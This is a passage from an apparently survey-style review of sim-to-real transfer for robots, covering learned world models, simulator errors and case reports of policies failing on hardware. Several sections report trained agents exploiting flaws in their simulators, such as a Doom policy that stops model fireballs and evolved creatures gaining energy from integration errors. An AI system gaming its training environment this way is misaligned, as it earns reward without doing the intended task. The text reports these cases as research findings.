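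Truong and colleagues limit their conclusion to tasks with high-level commands, such as navigation, and say that walking and dexterous manipulation need detailed simulation. This agrees with the earlier results on the Minitaur and ANYmal, whose policies controlled the joints directly and failed without a good motor model.

Later work has mostly added detail selectively. Sato and colleagues combined realistic images with simple physics. Bjelonic and colleagues modelled the joints closely but warned that adding parameters indiscriminately can make them impossible to tell apart. Rizvi and Tomar also discuss two studies of simulators that cannot match reality whatever their settings. *AdaptSim* argues that it can be better to adjust such a simulator for success at the task than to match the physics as closely as possible. Valassakis and colleagues found that simply applying random forces during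 training worked about as well as methods that adapt while the robot is running.

Accuracy therefore seems to matter most in the parts of the simulator that the policy acts on directly, if engineers can measure them. Elsewhere, extra detail slows training and gives the policy more errors to exploit.

### How engineers learn what to measure

Even a simulator built from component data may depend on earlier runs of the task, because engineers have to know which effects to include. Tan and colleagues first used a motor model in which torque rises in proportion to current. The real Minitaur often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet, even though the same controller worked in simulation. They realised that the real motor's torque levels off at high currents and corrected the model. The correction describes only the motor, but failed runs on the robot had shown it was needed. They also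 cut the trotting policy's inputs to four numbers after some policies with more inputs had failed on the robot.

Bjelonic and colleagues fit the same five kinds of parameters to more than ten robots, including humanoids and robot hands. Engineers may therefore know what to measure on a familiar type of machine before its first run. But a new type of machine may have an important effect that nobody has thought to include in the simulator.

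Practising other tasks on the same machine can reveal some of these effects. Gao and colleagues also tested their ankle correction on a basketball player's celebration, a motion absent from its training data. The average error in body position fell from 159 to 112 mm, a larger improvement than for the kick. But the celebration involves balancing on one leg, as did one of the recorded motions.

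## Experiments with learned world models

System identification and residual models improve a hand-built simulator. A world model is a neural network that replaces the simulator. It is trained on recordings of earlier actions to predict what will follow a new one. Engineers do not have to model each object or write equations for its motion, but they need recordings that cover what the robot will do.

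### Training and using a world model

The recordings consist of observations, usually camera images, and the actions taken between them. Training often has two stages. First, a network learns to compress each image into a list of numbers, called a code, from which the image can be rebuilt. A second network, $f$, then learns to predict the next code from recent codes and actions. If $z_t$ is the code at step $t$ and $a_t$ the action, a simple version of training looks for the network with the smallest average squared error over all $T$ recorded steps:

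$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\left\|f(z_{t-N},\dots,z_t,\;a_{t-N},\dots,a_t)-z_{t+1}\right\|^2$$

To use the network as a simulator, we start from the code of a real image, choose an action and use $f$ to predict the next code. We feed that prediction back in at the next step, so soon all the codes in the input are the network's own predictions. Versions for reinforcement learning also predict rewards or whether the episode has ended.

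Researchers use world models in three ways. They train a policy inside the model, as they would in a physics simulator. They use the model to plan while the robot is running, by predicting the results of many candidate actions and executing the best one. They also run trained policies in the model to estimate how well those policies will do on the real robot.

### An agent that exploited its own model

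In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a small policy entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the video game Doom, then ran it in the actual game. The player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). To build the model, Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained it to predict the compressed code for the next frame and whether the player dies.

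In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that stopped the model's monsters from shooting during some episodes. When a fireball began to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a policy usually reaches situations far from the recordings, where the model's predictions are wrong. Their policy also received the model's internal memory as an input, which made the model's flaws easier to find. *AI Finds A Way*, a 2026 retelling, describes the policy as optimizing against the quirks of a neural network.

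Their remedy was to make the model noisier. It assigns probabilities to several possible next codes and draws one at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and ran it 100 times in the game:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
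| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions score 210 in the game. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, so the policy scored almost perfectly there without learning to dodge. At 1.15, the model was harder than the game, and the policy did better in the game than in training. Too much noise made learning difficult. However, the policy trained at 1.30 had much more consistent scores than the one trained at 1.15, with a standard deviation of 139 compared with 556, and consistency can matter more than the average when there is only one attempt.

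The noise had a similar effect to domain randomization, since a policy can't rely on a flaw that appears only some of the time. But the scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so they couldn't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Comparing the five policies took 500 episodes of the actual game.

### Learning on real robots

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber suggested repeatedly running the policy in the real environment, adding the new recordings to the training data and retraining. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) did this on four physical robots without a hand-built simulator. While a robot moved, a second program kept retraining the world model on everything recorded so far and trained the policy on predicted sequences of 16 steps. This loop tends to correct exploitation, because when the policy relies on an error in the model, the robot's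 next attempt goes badly and the recording helps correct the model.

One robot, a four-legged Unitree A1, started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, learned to stand 20 minutes later and walked after about an hour. With a standard learning method that had no world model, it learned to roll over but not to stand. When the researchers began pushing the walking robot with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. After 8 to 10 hours of learning, two robot arms moved objects between bins at close to the rate people achieved when steering the arms. One of the objects was soft, which would have made it hard to simulate.

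The same experiments show how much a learned policy can depend on the conditions in which it was trained. One robot arm near large windows had trained only after sunset. When the sun rose and lit the scene strongly, the arm's performance collapsed, and it needed about five hours of further training to recover.

DayDreamer avoids the sim-to-real gap by learning on the real robot, so its training data includes real failures. Like SimOpt, it therefore suits only robots that can withstand failures early in training, and Wu and colleagues note that long training wears out hardware.

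### Planning for arms in new laboratories

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a world model that planned for robot arms in laboratories from which it had no training data. The researchers first trained a network to fill in missing parts of videos, using more than a million hours of internet video. They then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of people steering Franka arms, including failed attempts. The predictor outputs codes instead of images. According to a survey also titled *World Models* (2026), the advantage is that such a model can learn what is predictable and relevant without reconstructing every detail.

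The robot plans each movement as follows:

1. It receives a photo of the goal, such as the gripper holding a cup.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate movements, and the model predicts the code that would follow each one.
3. The planner keeps the candidates whose predicted codes are closest to the goal photo's code and draws new candidates near them. It does this for ten rounds.
4. The robot makes the resulting movement, takes a new image and plans again.

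Each movement takes 16 seconds to plan. The researchers tested the system on real arms in two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a policy that maps images directly to movements, which they had fine-tuned on recordings from the same dataset:

| Task | Planning with V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
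| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach a position while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach a position while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a world model that generates video. Planning each movement took four minutes, and the robot never completed a pick-and-place task.

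These results are zero-shot, but the researchers gave the system some help. For pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photos of two intermediate stages, so the model did not have to work out the order of the steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand before choosing one that worked, so the reported trials were not strictly the system's first attempts in the real world.

The system also relied on making short movements and replanning from a new observation after each. The researchers capped movements at about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the recordings. In one example the correct movement was 10 cm, but the model rated a movement of about 5 cm as best. Replanning can make up for such errors, and in the reaching tests the hand always ended within 4 cm of its goal.

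### Training from recordings alone

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes an agent trained without any live practice. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Obtaining a diamond takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. An earlier version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it learned from 100 million steps of live play.

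Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the game, then to imitate the recorded players, and finally to improve by practising inside its world model. During this practice, a penalty kept the policy close to the imitated behaviour, which limited how far it could stray from the situations in the recordings.

Hafner and colleagues then ran the agent in the actual game for 1,000 one-hour episodes. It made an iron pickaxe, which is needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. Practice in the world model led to better results than imitation alone, with the largest gains at the hardest stages. The policy therefore transferred from the model to the game, but it was far from reliably obtaining a diamond on a first attempt.

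Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on robot recordings, and people could then steer a robot in the generated video to pick up objects or flip a bowl. Unlike V-JEPA 2, Dreamer 4 did not control a physical robot.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, tested training data from a world model on real arms. For each real task, they recorded about 600 episodes of a person moving the arms and objects around freely, which took about six hours. A person then steered a generated robot in real time to demonstrate the task. They trained policies on 100 of these demonstrations or on 100 real ones, and averaged the scores over several tasks, one of them in a conventional simulator:

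| Policy type | Trained on generated demonstrations | Trained on real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues call the results comparable, a description that fits the first two types better than it fits π0.5. Each real-world score comes from only ten trials. Exploitation of the model's flaws may be less of a danger with this method than with reinforcement learning, because a person demonstrating a task is not searching for them.

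### Testing policies in a world model

Wang and colleagues also used their model to test policies trained on real data. They ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks with 20 starting positions each. Scores in the model and on the real arms were strongly correlated, though on three tasks the model's scores were slightly higher than the real ones. The starting positions came from the same distribution as the model's training recordings, so the test provides little evidence of the model's accuracy in unfamiliar situations.

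In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind tested policies in unfamiliar situations. The team fine-tuned Veo 2, a commercial video generator, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after a series of commands. It then ran eight versions of a policy in the model on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, for eight seconds each, and people judged the generated videos. The resulting ranking of the versions was accurate, but their success rates were lower than on the real robot. One likely reason is that the model simulates contact with small objects poorly, so attempts that would succeed on the robot could fail in the video.

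The team then used an image editor to add unfamiliar things to the starting images, and built matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the model correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would hurt performance the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86. The generated videos also showed how the policy failed. For example, it reached for a more familiar banana when the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl.

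Such tests can reveal dangers before anyone builds the scene. In one generated video, the robot touched a person's hand while grabbing a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team saw the same unsafe behaviour when they recreated these scenes with props. They do not report how many hazards the model missed or how often it raised false alarms.

In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) automated the judging as well. Starting from images in RoboArena, a large set of real robot trials, they ran eight policies in a world model for 30 seconds at a time. A language model that can read images then scored each of the 4,186 generated videos from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their scores in the real trials. The test took about 100 hours on one graphics processor.

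The scoring system gives credit for partial progress. If an object falls apart in the video as the robot touches it, the policy still gets 3 points, so that it isn't penalized for the model's error. This makes the ranking fairer, but a score of 3 doesn't show whether the real robot would have finished the task. The correlation for plain success rates was lower, at 0.901.

The automatic judge was also too lenient. In about 100 videos that people checked, its scores were about one point too high on average, and it sometimes reported success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Other automatic judges are also error-prone. Li and colleagues' survey of AI-written robot programs cites a test of 13 judges in which the best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. Like errors in a simulator, a judge's leniency matters less for ranking policies than for deciding whether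 to run a particular plan.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft interior, a nuclear facility and a mine tunnel. The correlation was still 0.970, but they compared the results with the original real trials, which took place elsewhere. The ranking therefore stayed stable when the surroundings in the images changed, but they did not test whether the model correctly predicts what would happen in a real spacecraft or mine.

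### Why predictions fail where data is thin

Training a world model reduces its average prediction error over the recordings. It therefore corrects wrong predictions about situations that resemble thousands of recorded ones, but does not penalize wrong predictions about situations unlike any in the recordings.

Some world models generate objects that should not be there. In one of the Gemini Robotics team's videos, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling a different one. Hafner and colleagues saw a similar problem in Oasis, an earlier model of Minecraft. After a player placed a few blocks of a wall, Oasis continued the scene plausibly but added large structures that the player had not built.

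Contact is difficult to predict because a tiny difference can decide the outcome. Wang and colleagues' model normally uses images 128 pixels wide. If such an image covers 60 cm of table, each pixel covers almost 5 mm, so a grip that slips by 2 mm barely changes the picture. Failing to predict the slip therefore adds little to the training error, even if the robot drops the object a second later. In Jeon and colleagues' model, scenes were usually stable until the robot touched something, after which the object could disintegrate or change shape.

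Long predictions drift because the model predicts from its own output, so errors can accumulate as they do in a physics simulator. A common remedy is to add noise to the model's inputs during training, which teaches it to cope with imperfect predictions. Memory is also limited. Dreamer 4's model uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed over time. Wang and colleagues' model ran stably for more than ten minutes, but they compared its predictions with real recordings over only about 19 seconds. Stable video can still be wrong, as Jeon and colleagues found when some training methods kept the video plausible but made it follow the robot's commands less closely.

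Failures are often rare in recordings, especially in demonstrations by skilled people. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 grasps, and the ten that were 2 cm off-centre all failed. A model that predicts success for those ten is still right about 99.5% of the grasps. Training in that model would not teach a policy to centre its grip, and testing in it would not reveal the problem. To guard against overly optimistic predictions, Hafner and colleagues used recordings selected for success to train the policy, but not to train the model's predictions. Recording free play, as Wang and colleagues did, also captures more mistakes than recording only demonstrations. Neither approach supplies examples of failures that would wreck the machine, because engineers try to prevent them.

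### Whether learned models could replace physics engines

Researchers want to replace physics engines partly because they take so much work to use. According to the Gemini Robotics team, every object needs a digital model, soft objects and people are hard to simulate, and matching the images to real cameras can take months. A video model handles all of these in the same way and can learn from existing footage, most of which doesn't need a record of the actions. When Hafner and colleagues gave their model the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of footage, it still gained most of the accuracy that it would from having all of them.

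A learned model can also substitute for a physics engine within the range of its training data. Wang and colleagues trained one on 10,000 episodes of random pushing in the physics engine MuJoCo. Policies trained on demonstrations in the learned model performed about as well as those trained on demonstrations in MuJoCo.

The main objection to learned world models is that a model trained on past data is least reliable for actions nobody has tried. A physics engine calculates a hard push with the same equations as a gentle one. Its friction coefficient may be wrong, and it may leave out effects such as the flexing of the table, but it will keep a pushed box the same object, which a learned model does not guarantee. The 13 cm limit on V-JEPA 2's movements and the penalty that kept Dreamer 4 close to human play both address this weakness by avoiding unfamiliar actions. The Gemini Robotics team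 also acknowledges that the structure of a physics simulator may be useful for tasks with a lot of contact.

Hafner and colleagues tested whether a world model could predict the effects of actions in places where its training data didn't record any. They trained a model on video from Minecraft's three regions, which look very different, but included the players' actions for only one. In the other two, the model still achieved 76% to 80% of the improvement that a full record of actions would have given. But an earlier model trained without any video of one of the regions made poor predictions there.

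How far to trust a learned model therefore depends on what is new about the plan. Dreamer 4 improved on its imitation-trained starting point by making better use of familiar actions, and a first real attempt might likewise combine familiar steps in a new order. If the plan includes a step unlike any in the recordings, such as drilling into an unknown material, the model has little to base a prediction on. A physics engine can still apply general laws, although it needs the material's properties. A direct test would run both kinds of simulator on the same unrecorded actions and compare their predictions with what a real robot does, but none of these studies did this.

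## Case reports of policies that failed on real hardware

Success rates measure how often policies fail on real robots but rarely show why. The best case reports trace a single failure from an error in the simulator, through what the policy learned, to what the robot did. They also help readers judge whether engineers could have anticipated the error, which matters most when the robot gets only one attempt.

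### Exploiting the physics engine

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, including several accounts of simulator exploitation. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved swimming creatures in a simulator that used the Euler method, which treats speeds and forces as constant during each time step. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

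The method's error grows with the speed of the twitching. If a body part swings like a weight on a spring, the simplest form of the Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

$$1 + \omega^2\,\Delta t^2$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of the step and $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second. With steps of 0.01 seconds, one swing per second adds 48% to the energy in a second, while five swings per second multiply it by about 12,000. Once Sims had patched this and other exploits, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

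Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground, and the force that pushed the cells back out made the robots vibrate across the floor. The team added damping, raised the minimum body size and changed the time-step rule. In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved a brake for aircraft landing on a carrier and got nearly perfect solutions suspiciously fast. The solutions produced forces too large for the computer to store, which the program recorded as zero.

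These three exploits were found in simulation. Kadian and colleagues found another, wall-sliding in navigation policies, that reached a real robot. It came from a deliberate simulator feature. According to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020), video game engines let characters slide along walls to make them easier for people to control, and several robot simulators did the same by default. Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in Habitat.

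Physics engine errors can also make a good policy look bad. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied simulated episodes in which a policy placed a can in a basket and the can then shot out, in one case at 22 m/s. The engine, PhysX, had calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, typically by 21.5 mm, when the two were not touching. It then removed the overlap within one 4-millisecond step, which requires a speed of 5.4 m/s. The false overlaps came from a fixed threshold in the collision calculation. With a smaller threshold, one policy's successes on five container tasks rose from 89 to 98 out of 100.

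Zhou and colleagues could establish the cause because they replayed recorded episodes exactly and changed one setting at a time. When they limited how fast the physics engine could push the object away, 21 of 40 failures became successes. But 10 of 19 successes became failures, perhaps because a can that shot out had sometimes landed back in the basket. Nobody can replay a real robot's failure this precisely, so diagnoses on hardware are less certain.

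### Contact and friction

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), a robot arm swings a ball on a string into a cup. The simulated string could pass through the arm, so nothing in training taught the policy to keep the two apart. On the real robot, the string sometimes wrapped around the arm. The ball also sometimes bounced out of the cup. The researchers think better-tuned contact settings could make this less likely.

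In *Leave It Better Than Found* (2026), a small wheeled robot had to push a box into position. The simulation simply set the box's speed from the robot's motion and the contact angle. The real box had high friction with the floor, so pushes slipped or turned it too little. The robot often needed several pushes, but because it kept replanning from the box's measured position, the simulation's error did not necessarily reduce its performance.

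### Delays and motor limits

Delay can turn the best behaviour in a simulator into a bad one on the robot. Suppose a policy tries to remove a fraction $k$ of its position error $x$ at every step, but its measurements arrive one step late:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - k\,x_{t-1}$$

In a simulator without the delay, $k = 1$ removes the whole error in one step, so training favours it. With the delay, the same policy produces errors that repeat the cycle 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 indefinitely. A policy with $k = 0.25$ would shrink the error towards zero on the robot, but it scores worse in the simulator because it corrects errors more slowly.

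*Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reports a similar case on a vehicle. Of four policies, the one trained with perfect sensing and immediate responses scored best in simulation, but its score dropped sharply on the real vehicle. It had learned to switch its commands abruptly between extremes. The researchers conclude that training must include actuator delays. However, the same policy also scored best in simulated tests with noise and delays, so the modelled delays do not fully explain the failure.

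Tan and colleagues traced some of the Minitaur's problems to how their simulator controlled motors. It calculated the force needed to meet the controller's target at the end of each time step, whereas a real controller reacts to the current position and speed. When gains were high, so that small errors caused strong reactions, simulated motors could stay stable while real ones oscillated. The team replaced the motor model and checked the new one against the recorded movement of a single motor.

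Simulating a hardware inaccuracy during training does not always make a policy work on the real robot. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) tested policies on a robot whose motors did not deliver exactly the requested torque. The policy trained with perfect torque performed worst. A second policy, trained with simulated torque errors, seemed robust in simulation, but its feet still collided on the real robot. Walking became much more stable only when the policy also received measurements of motor current, which indicate the torque actually delivered.

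The humanoid in *FRASA* (2024) trembled, and the researchers blamed the simulator's simple friction model for the motors. They lowered the motor gains in both the simulator and the robot. In *Learning to Open Doors with an Aerial Manipulator* (2023), a flying robot opened a door in six seconds, but its speed oscillated. The researchers blamed unmodeled actuator dynamics and limited how large a movement the policy could command, which made the robot slower and smoother. Neither fix confirms the diagnosis, because weaker or smaller commands would reduce shaking from many causes.

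A more accurate simulator doesn't always prevent shaking. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports that policies tended to transfer worse with the controller gains that best matched simulated motion to real motion. It suggests that stiff controllers follow the policy's mistakes too closely. Sending commands less often reduced the shaking.

### Sensing

Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, tested a system that searches buildings for objects such as fridges. On a four-legged Spot robot it succeeded in 30 of 66 trials (45%), compared with a reported 54% in simulation. In two trials the robot tried to walk through glass that its sensors had not detected, and an operator had to stop it.

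Motion blur had also made the system miss large objects in early tests, so the team lowered the confidence threshold for reporting a detection. In the main test, 15 of the 36 failures were false detections, which a lower threshold can make more common. The real test also used more kinds of objects and a different type of building, so sensing may not explain the whole difference in success rates.

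Policies can also fail because a robot's estimate of its own position is wrong. Shehata (2026), in *From Festival Video to the Stage*, trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to perform a Japanese festival dance. The robot's position estimate drifts, but training had included only random jitter, which averages out, so the policy learned to rely on the estimate. On the real robot, it followed the drift sideways and could fall. Shehata added a constant error to the estimate in each training episode, up to 15 cm in each direction. The new policy danced for 22 seconds on a hard floor without a safety rope, whereas the previous version had completed the dance only on a foam mat with someone steadying it.

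This comparison is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the floors differed and, judging from the log, the new version may have been tried only once. Later versions completed the dance without the constant error in their own training, but they started from the weights of the version trained with it.

### Heat, batteries and wear

Most simulators give motors unlimited power. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a robot to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. Its first jumps drew so much current that the battery voltage collapsed and the robot browned out. The team added a battery model in which the voltage moves towards

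$$V = 51 - 0.0375\,S$$

where $S$ is the sum of all joint torques in newton metres, with a minimum of 30 volts. They penalized voltages below 40, which the model reaches when the torques stay at about 293 newton metres. The robot never browned out again, and it completed the whole sequence in 14 of 15 trials. But the team had fitted the battery model to recordings of real jumps, and a similar model of motor heat to real failures.

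The effect of the battery may appear only near a robot's limits. *Battery-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Aggressive Quadrotor Flight* (2026) compares three policies flying in circles. At 3.36 m/s, all three stayed within about 4 cm of the path on average. At 3.84 m/s, the typical error was 14.3 cm for the standard policy, 7.2 cm for one that received the battery voltage, and 8.5 cm for a third that did not receive it, so most of the improvement did not come from the voltage information. At 4.08 m/s, the third policy did worse than the standard one, while the policy with voltage information still did best.

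Motor heat builds up more slowly than voltage drops. The neck motor of Disney's robot snowman in *Olaf* (2025) reached 100 °C within 40 seconds under a policy trained without a heat penalty. With the penalty, the robot repeated the same motion for an hour and its temperature levelled off. In *FALCON* (2025), a simulated humanoid carried more than 3 kg per arm, but overheating wrist motors limited the real one to about 2 kg. Robots can also overheat under conventional controllers. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the robot overheated after 34 minutes under the manufacturer's controller, but its temperature levelled off at about 60 °C under the learned policy.

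Wear is harder to document because it changes a robot gradually. Running Shehata's final policy, a robot finished a 9.7-minute performance about 1.5 m behind its starting point, further than it had drifted with the same policy three months earlier. Shehata suspects that the calibration of the joints and motion sensor had changed but has not confirmed it.

### Software that changes between simulator and robot

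Another of Shehata's failures came from the file that transfers a policy to the robot. The file also contains settings such as how stiffly each joint holds its position. The training program randomized physical parameters, and some of the random values ended up in these settings. The robot loaded the file without an error message, then trembled, veered and fell. Exporting the same policy again produced a different kind of instability.

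Shehata changed the export program and wrote a check that detects bad files and a tool that repairs them without retraining. The paper describes the mechanism only in general terms, so it is hard to verify. It reports checked files only for the third version, which had the new position errors, and later ones. Bad settings may therefore have contributed to the second version's poor performance, which would further weaken the evidence for that fix.

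Update rates can also differ between simulation and hardware. In *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026), the policy trained at 20 updates per second but ran on real robots at up to 120. Their laser scanners delivered only 34 readings per second, so at high rates the policy issued several commands based on the same reading. How smoothly the robots moved and how far apart they stayed depended on the update rate.

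### Failures that a short test misses

A brief test on a safety rope reveals dangerous failures such as trembling and immediate falls, but problems with heat and drift take longer tests to detect. Shehata's simulated episodes lasted only ten seconds, and the final policy completed 99.7% of them. If the risk of failure were the same in every ten seconds, the policy would have about an 84% chance of completing 9.7 minutes, even in the simulator.

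Other failures depend on where the robot goes. Chua and colleagues' robot walked towards glass in 2 of 66 trials. At that rate, a set of ten trials would miss the problem 74% of the time. Both incidents began from the same one of two starting positions, so testing only from the other might never have revealed the problem. Shehata's policies, trained on rigid ground, reliably failed on foam. Shehata proposes varying the softness of the ground in training but has not tried it.

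### Failures without a clear cause

In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026), a quadrotor flew through a series of narrow gaps in simulation but crashed at the second or third gap in physical tests. The researchers suggest that small errors accumulate and leave less room for correction, though the real and simulated flights did not differ significantly after the first gap.

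*Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a simulator using recordings of the humanoid robot Digit failing to walk backward. Digit fell too early and in too many different ways for the recordings to show what was wrong with the simulator. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed in the same way. Recordings of a failed policy may therefore not contain enough information to correct the simulator for the next one.

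### Known omissions and unlisted causes

These reports include 18 failures or clear losses of performance on real robots:

| Mechanism | Visible at once | Visible only in some trials or conditions, or after long use |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exploitation | Sliding along walls | |
| Contact and friction | Slipping box | Tangled string; foam floor |
| Delay and motor limits | Minitaur; suspension; colliding feet; trembling humanoid; oscillation at the door | |
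| Sensing | | Glass; position drift |
| Heat and battery | Brownout | Hot neck; hot wrists; fast circles |
| Software | Corrupted settings | |
| Unexplained | Walking backward | Narrow gaps |

The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists sources of the reality gap with their symptoms, which helps separate known omissions from unlisted causes. Of the 16 failures with a proposed cause, 15 fit an entry in the survey at least loosely. The exception is the corrupted settings. The survey recommends using the same software in simulation and on the robot, but it does not mention random training values leaking into the robot's settings. Shehata believes that nobody had reported this kind of failure before.

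Engineers could have anticipated less than the 15 matches suggest. Aljalbout and colleagues compiled their list after several of the failures had happened. Some entries are very broad, such as contact dynamics, which covers both a slipping box and a foam floor. An engineer can also know that batteries sag without knowing how far the voltage will drop during a jump.

### Why the cases do not give a failure rate

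The number of cases in each group depends heavily on what researchers choose to publish. Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and say that most such stories spread only by word of mouth, because researchers treat them as obstacles to fix and move past. Chua and colleagues found that several earlier papers on the same navigation task reported successful runs on robots without analysing the failures. Papers also often describe a failure in order to introduce the method that fixed it, which probably makes fixable causes look more common than they are.

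Failures can be hard to count even from a careful log. Shehata's table of hardware trials lists no falls after the first version, but according to the text, the third version fell while balancing on one leg, someone had to catch the fifth at the end of the dance, and the sixth fell on foam. The table also lists the second version's two runs as full performances, although someone steadied the robot.

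Engineers about to run a policy on a real robot for the first time would want to know how often policies fail for a reason that nobody had listed. These reports don't establish that rate. One of the 16 explained failures had such a cause, but either of the two unexplained failures might have had one too, and nobody knows how many other policies ran on real robots without a published report.

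## The record of simulation-trained robots in races and daily use

Opponents and customers see simulation-trained robots fail as well as succeed in races and commercial use. By then, however, developers have usually run the robot many times in the real world and corrected what went wrong, so its results reflect that work as well as its training in simulation.

### Walking

Walking robots have the strongest record. Takahiro Miki and colleagues reported in 2022 that the four-legged robot ANYmal, using a policy they had trained in simulation, had finished an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. The robot used depth sensors to detect the shape of the ground, but the policy had learned to rely on measurements from the legs when the depth readings were misleading, for example in deep snow. By then, their laboratory had been running simulation-trained policies on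 ANYmal for at least three years.

In 2025 the robotics company Figure described a walking policy for its humanoid robot, Figure 02, in *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning*. Figure trained one network on thousands of simulated robots with different physical properties, exposing them to varied terrain, trips, slips and shoves. The robots accumulated years of simulated practice in a few hours. Figure says the policy then worked on real robots without additional tuning, and it showed ten of them walking, controlled by the same network "with no tweaks or changes".

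Part of the correction happens on the robot, where a feedback loop controls the motors' torque about a thousand times a second to compensate for errors in the simulator's motor model. Similar errors made the Minitaur and ANYmal robots fall in earlier experiments.

Figure does not report how far the robots walked, how often they fell or how many earlier policies it had tried on them. The phrase about tweaks means that all ten robots could share one network, and doesn't describe the policy's first run on hardware.

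Other walking and climbing robots needed very different amounts of real-world work:

| Robot | Result on hardware | Real-world work beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| ANYmal (Hwangbo and colleagues, 2019) | Walked at up to 1.5 m/s | Less than four minutes of motor recordings |
| Figure 02 (Figure, 2025) | Ten robots walked with one network | Not reported |
| Humanoid on monkey bars (Ongan and colleagues, 2026) | Completed 14 of 15 trials | Recordings of jumps and failures, used to model the battery and motor heat |
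| Dancing humanoid (Shehata, 2026) | Performed for 9.7 minutes | Trials of several earlier versions, including falls |

It is hard to tell which techniques account for these results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the Reality Gap* that researchers had tested the usual techniques on different robots, so nobody could separate the effect of a technique from that of the robot. They therefore compared the techniques on a single humanoid.

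### Swift's races against human champions

Drone races have an opponent and a clock, so their results are easier to judge than those of a company's demonstration. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions through a course of seven gates. Each race was three laps of 75 m. Swift used only its own camera and motion sensors, and it had the same weight, shape and propulsion as the pilots' drones.

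The team prepared it in four steps:

1. Train a policy in a simulator whose aerodynamics they had fitted to flight data from the race track.
2. Fly that policy on the real track, using motion-capture cameras in the room to tell it where it was. Three flights gave about 50 seconds of data.
3. Compare the recordings with the simulator, and add learned corrections for the drone's motion and for its estimates of its own position.
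4. Continue training in the corrected simulator, then fly without the motion-capture cameras.

Errors in the simulated motion were largely repeatable, so the simulator applies the error found in the five most similar recorded moments. Errors in the position estimate varied from flight to flight, so Kaufmann and colleagues fitted a statistical model that generates a new, smoothly drifting error for each simulated flight. A second round of corrections brought almost no further improvement.

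Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest race time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by hitting the opponent's drone, four by hitting a gate and only two because it was slower.

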